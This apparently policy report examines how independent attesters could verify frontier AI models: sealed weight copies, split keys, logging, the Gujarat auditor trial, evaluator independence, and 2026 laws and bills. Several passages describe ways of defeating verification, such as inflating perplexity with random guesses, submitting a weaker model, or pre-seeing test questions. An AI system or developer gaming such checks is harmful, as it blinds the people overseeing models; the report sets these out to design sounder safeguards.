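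Split keys are the best answer to this too, because no single holder can open the copy. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), which considers escrow of the identities of people behind AI agents, also finds that splitting control protects best against abuse. It advises against escrow with a government that courts cannot restrain. Keyholders in different countries would find it harder to collude, but they might also refuse to cooperate when an attester urgently needed the model.

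### From training to six months after release

Suppose the developer in the worked example wants a certificate that its new model was trained with less than 10^26 FLOP on a registered set of chips and passed a stated series of safety tests. The main run takes 6.2×10^25 FLOP, and the developer plans to follow it with reinforcement learning that will take another 10^25 FLOP.

| When | What happens | Who holds what |
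| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | The attester registers the 20,000 chips. Both sides choose a random number that generates the initial weights | The attester holds hashes of the initial weights, code and data |
| Days 1–90 | The developer hashes its checkpoints and logs every hour, and a timestamping service signs the hashes | The developer keeps the files. The cloud provider sends its chip-hours directly to the attester |
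| Days 91–120 | Reinforcement learning brings the total to 7.2×10^25 FLOP | The attester holds the hash of the final weights, and recomputes a sample of the training |
| Days 121–140 | The attester tests the final weights with unused questions | The attester holds the questions and transcripts. An encrypted copy of the weights goes into the sealed safe, with the key split three ways |
| Day 150 | The developer compresses the model and releases it. The attester observes the compression and repeats the main tests on the result | The public register holds both hashes |
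| Four months after release | The developer fine-tunes the model with 3×10^24 FLOP | The register gains a third hash, and the attester tests the new version |
| Six months after release | The attester arrives unannounced, checks the seal and hashes the weights on randomly chosen servers | The certificate reaches its final date, and the attester decides whether to renew it |

After the fine-tuning, the safety finding no longer applies to the model on sale, because its weights are not the ones that were tested. The compute finding still holds, since the total is only 7.5×10^25 FLOP. The attester should therefore give the two findings separate expiry conditions, even if they appear on the same page.

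A certificate can remain valid despite a break in the records. If the hourly hashes stop for nine hours during the main run, the registered chips could have performed at most 1.3×10^24 FLOP in that time, even at full 8-bit speed. The attester can add this to the total and still certify that it is below the threshold. If the hashes stop for more than about eight days, the unrecorded computation could exceed the 2.8×10^25 FLOP remaining below the threshold, and the attester would have to withdraw the compute finding unless other records filled the gap.

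Weights with an unregistered hash on a server would be more serious, because the attester could not tell when the developer had installed them. The safety finding would be void from the last date on which the attester had found only registered versions. A broken seal on the safe would matter less if the copy inside still matched its hash, although the developer would need to investigate a possible theft. Evidence that the developer had seen the test questions beforehand would void the safety finding from the start.

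The compute finding would also be void if the developer had used unregistered chips for this model. None of these custody arrangements would reveal that on its own, since they are generally weakest at showing that records are complete.

| Arrangement | Identity | Completeness | Accuracy | Currency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fingerprint register | Strong, if somebody independent hashes the released weights | No help | No help | Reveals a change when somebody hashes the model again |
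| Sealed copy on site | Preserves the tested model for comparison | No help, since other versions may exist | Allows the attester to repeat a doubtful test | Covers only the stored version |
| Third-party escrow | Preserves the tested model even if the developer closes | No help, since other versions may exist | Allows a repeat test, if someone checked the deposit | Requires a deposit for each new version |
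| Split control | Prevents either side from opening the copy alone | No help | Allows a repeat test if enough keyholders agree | Covers only the stored version |
| Questions held by the evaluator | Fixes which test the model took | Does not reveal the developer's other tests | Prevents inflated scores while the questions stay secret | Weakens each time the questions reach the developer's server |
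| Use-once questions | Fixes which test the model took | Does not reveal the developer's other tests | Prevents gains from memorising earlier tests | Allows a fresh test after each change |
| Append-only logs | Connect the final weights to earlier checkpoints | Reveal deleted entries, but not jobs that nobody logged | Prevent later edits, but not false entries | Show when recorded changes happened |
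| Seals and cameras | Show whether anyone has opened or replaced equipment | Help to confirm a count of registered chips | Make it harder to tamper with measuring devices | Show whether anyone has interfered since the last visit |

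## Who appoints, pays and holds the attester to account

An attester with a sealed copy of the weights and its own test questions may still hesitate to publish a bad result about the company that pays it. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution auditing in Gujarat, India, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors, then measured how honestly the auditors reported (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

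### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to submit yearly audits. The plant hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the plant and the state regulator. In one trial, plants that stayed under this system paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, would have cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were therefore probably reporting measurements they had never taken.

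The two-year trial covered 473 plants. About half stayed under the old system, and the other half had four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the result.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

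Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant met the pollution standard. The changes reduced that share by 80%, to about 6%. Plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants cut the most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them and would now receive more accurate readings.

These results fit the earlier formula for how much a certificate is worth, in which false passes make up a share (1 − p)f of all claims. If 40% of the readings should have failed, then f, the share of those that passed anyway, fell from about 0.73 to 0.15, and the probability that a passing reading was true rose from 67% to 91%.

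Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that the same firm reported more truthfully when the plant had not chosen it, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest firms.

Gujarat had several of the safeguards that people now propose for AI auditors. The regulator certified audit teams, required technical degrees and recertified them every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify a firm that filed false reports. The 29% rate of false passes occurred under these rules.

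The trial cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Higher pay alone is an unlikely explanation, because an honest audit cost the auditor about 26,000 rupees more than the usual one, while pay rose by only about 21,000. The changes also did little to get more plants to submit audits, since about three in ten submitted none under either system.

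Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other industries. Two engineers with the same equipment should get similar pollution readings, but two competent AI evaluators may get very different results because one wrote better prompts. Paying evaluators to agree might therefore encourage them to copy each other's methods. The trial is a better guide to work that a second attester can repeat exactly, such as adding up chip-hours or rerunning a fixed test. Random assignment was also practical in Gujarat because it had 42 audit firms in the first year.

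### How AI evaluators get their work and money

Anthropic and OpenAI chose the evaluators that work inside the companies. In Illinois too, the developer will choose its auditor and pay for the audit. The Illinois General Assembly bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the developer from making any payment depend on the audit's results. These rules are useful, but the developer can still hire a different auditor the next year, as Gujarat's plants could.

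METR says it does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it uses the free model access and computing credits they provide. Refusing fees removes one source of pressure, but a company that dislikes a report can still withdraw access. That might hurt METR more than losing a fee, since much of its work requires unreleased models. Donations fund this kind of work, but Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropic funding too unpredictable to support all the assessments that governments and the public want.

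Evaluators' staff can have a conflict of interest if they own shares in an AI company, often because they used to work there and cannot yet sell them. An evaluator can also have a conflict if it sells other services to the company it examines. Arthur Andersen earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud. An AI evaluator would be in a similar position if it also sold the developer help with fixing its models.

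People also move between developers and the organisations that scrutinise them. Two contributors to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing California's AI law, have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI. The guide discloses both moves, and the contributors were advising on policy, not certifying a model. But an evaluator who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to avoid offending it. Requiring evaluators to wait before joining a company they had assessed would help, though it would also make them harder to recruit.

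Recruitment is already difficult. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most researchers who can evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them, and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go into the private sector.

The shortage of evaluators and clients also makes random checks less effective. In Gujarat, an audit team could audit up to 15 plants a year. If each audit had a 20% chance of a repeat inspection, a team that falsified all 15 would have a 96% chance of at least one repeat. At the same rate, an AI auditor with two clients would have only a 36% chance. Whoever oversees AI auditors should therefore repeat part of every audit.

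### Remedies and their problems

Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading AI companies each pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. In 2025 they put this at about $10–50 million per company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and choose and pay the assessors. The proposal includes two of the four changes from Gujarat: payment from a central pool and assignment by someone other than the company.

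If contributions were voluntary, a company could stop paying after an unfavorable report. Legislators could prevent this by imposing a levy instead. New York and Illinois already plan to charge large developers for the cost of administering their AI laws.

Developers would also have good reason to worry about letting in an evaluator they had not chosen, since a careless one could leak model weights. The fund could list evaluators with adequate security, let the developer strike out any with a conflict of interest, and choose at random from the rest. However, if the developer could strike out names without giving reasons, the list might be too short for this to work.

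Koivula and Tlaie also propose rotating assessors after a set period, as the United Kingdom requires for the auditors of listed companies. Rotation limits an evaluator's dependence on one client, but it sacrifices knowledge that takes a long time to acquire. METR changed its view of several possible bottlenecks at Anthropic during an 11-week assessment, and a replacement would have had to learn much of the same material. An overlap between the outgoing and incoming evaluators would reduce this loss.

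Accreditation would help a hospital or small government that can't judge an evaluator's competence. A recognised body would check the evaluator's methods, security and independence against a standard. But Gujarat's auditors were already certified, so accredited evaluators' work would still need checking. Standards for AI tests could also become outdated quickly.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, is meant to address this by licensing several competing verification organisations and letting the government revoke the licence of any whose work proves unreliable. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this approach, argues that competition would improve the verifiers' methods. But if developers choose their verifier, competition could reward leniency, as it did in Gujarat. The threat of losing a licence would be weak if only three organisations could do the work and the regulator needed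 all of them.

After Enron, Congress created the PCAOB to oversee the auditors of public companies. It decides who may audit these companies, investigates auditors and fines them, but the companies still hire and pay their auditors. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a July Bloomberg report that the Trump administration was considering an AI watchdog modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokerages. Such a body could repeat evaluators' work, as the college engineers did in Gujarat, but it would need the same scarce experts and access to the same secrets. If it depended on AI companies for money and staff, it would have some of the evaluators' conflicts of interest.

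Liability would make a false certificate expensive for whoever signed it. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer and would lose the contract by reporting the truth. If a false certificate has a 5% chance of being discovered, the penalty must exceed $40 million before the expected loss from lying outweighs that year's fee. Few nonprofits could pay that, and a judgment against a bankrupt attester is worth little, as at Bayonne. Unlimited liability might also drive careful evaluators out of the market. A better rule would penalise evaluators who knew a statement was false or had not done the work they described, but not those who missed a danger despite competent testing.

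Insurers could demand attestations because they lose money when a risk turns out to be larger than they thought. The German inspection bodies known as TÜV grew out of an association that businessmen founded to inspect and insure steam boilers after a fatal explosion in 1865. Koivula and Tlaie hope that insurers will charge less to AI companies that undergo credible assessments, but they acknowledge that one AI failure could affect many customers at once. Insurers have limited reason to investigate the worst disasters, because an insurer whose policy pays at most $500 million loses the same amount whether the damage is $1 billion or $100 billion. Insurance is therefore more promising as a check on ordinary failures than on catastrophic ones.

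### What the law requires in December 2026

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can itself investigate a general-purpose model. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Commission could now restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

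Koivula and Tlaie note that the EU's Code of Practice, which developers may sign to help show that they comply with the Act, also requires independent assessments in some cases. The developer finds the evaluator. The Code makes exceptions if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer searched for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. The second exception could be important while there are so few qualified evaluators.

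California's legislators removed an audit requirement from SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, before passing it. Singer and colleagues describe the resulting law as "trust but verify", in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence, and government bodies check what they say. Their guide also calls for California to strengthen its system of outside assessment. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, both California and New York ask developers to describe how they use third parties but don't require an audit. A company could comply by truthfully stating that it had used no third parties.

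New York's RAISE Act lost its audit requirement in the same way, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the final version takes effect in January 2027 and lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write rules. The office may consider further reporting requirements, but it is unclear whether these could include audits.

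Of the three states, only Illinois requires an independent audit, starting in 2028. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation, such as failing to have an audit, and up to $3 million for each later one. Koivula and Tlaie's figure of $10–50 million is in the same range as the average fee for auditing a large American company. If AI audits cost anything like that, paying the fine could be cheaper, although bad publicity might still deter a developer from skipping the audit.

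The Illinois Act has no specific penalty for an auditor who signs a false report, although general laws against fraud could apply. State officials receive a redacted copy of the report. They can ask for access to the report, but even then the developer may remove material to protect trade secrets, security or public safety.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, covers Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. It commits them to internal controls, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees the results. President Trump called it morally binding. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord has no legal force or penalties and doesn't name the auditors or the technical standards they should apply.

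The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. They have until 31 January to set minimum internal standards for their technical controls, so the auditors may start before there are any standards to check. There is no deadline for finishing the audits. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups argued that audits must be mandatory and independent, because companies decide how far voluntary commitments go.

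*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious proposals that were before Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None is law, and any that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced.

| Measure | Who verifies | Access | Penalty or power |
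| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | European Commission, or experts it appoints | Documents and the model, including source code | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; restrictions on sale |
| California's SB 53 | State authorities, with no required auditor | Mainly what the developer discloses | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | State authorities, with no required auditor | Mainly what the developer discloses | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
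| Illinois Act | Auditor hired by the developer | All materials reasonably necessary, with limits on copying | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, for the developer |
| White House Accord | Auditor or evaluator hired by the company | Not specified | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private organisations | The developer's safety practices and its response to risks | Government could block dangerous models |
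| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Models awaiting release | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Models before internal or external use | Government could block release; developers liable for harm to third parties from unintended actions |

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest in making evaluators independent of developers, because the government would employ them. But the government would have to compete for the same few experts, and most of the measures would take 18 months to start. Government evaluators could also come under political pressure to pass or fail a particular company's model.

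The FRONTIER Act has changed since Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced it in July. The original version would have let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for disobeying, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). It would also have replaced state laws on frontier safety, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, and so might have ended the Illinois audits before they began. The December version leaves stronger state laws in place but sets no binding federal safety standards.

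Under Anthropic's draft bill, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review large developers and would have to report certain imminent dangers to the department within 72 hours (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). This reporting duty would be valuable because the developer could not keep such a finding private. But only a federal judge could then halt the model, and the bill would override some state laws on outside evaluation. The developer could also pay its evaluator if the payment did not affect the evaluator's independence (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*). The Gujarat trial suggests that this condition would be hard to enforce if the developer also chose the evaluator.

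Even a mandatory audit may achieve little if its scope is too narrow. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites a 2021 New York City law on auditing AI hiring tools, which appears to have covered too little to change employers' behaviour much.

### A limit based on perplexity

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. Hashim and colleagues describe this as a call for standards to keep people in control. A company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity as the measure.

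Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. The tester shows the model a passage one token at a time and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next:

Perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If the model gave three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens.

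Four days after the proposal, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's own perplexity figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to collaborate. He also objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became far more capable.

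A developer could easily game the score by mixing the model's predictions half and half with random guesses across 100,000 possible tokens. This would roughly halve the probability of each correct token and double the perplexity, but the model's first choice would stay the same. Perplexity also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. If a model treats a word as one token and gives it a probability of 1/16, its perplexity on that word is 16. If it splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, although it predicted the word equally well. The companies would therefore have to agree on a common unit, such as perplexity per character.

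A company would probably hold back its models only if it believed that its rivals were doing the same, and each would have a commercial reason to make its own models look weaker. Self-reported scores would therefore be poor evidence. An attester would need to calculate the score from a committed copy of the weights, using its own software and text that the developer had not seen, and repeat the measurement as training continued. The zkLLMPoT system can prove such a score, but only for models much smaller than the leading ones.

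The companies could appoint one attester jointly and pay it from a common fund, so that no single company could replace it after an unwelcome result. The attester would still have to establish that each company had submitted its most capable model, because a company with a stronger model on undeclared chips could submit a weaker one and receive an accurate score for it.
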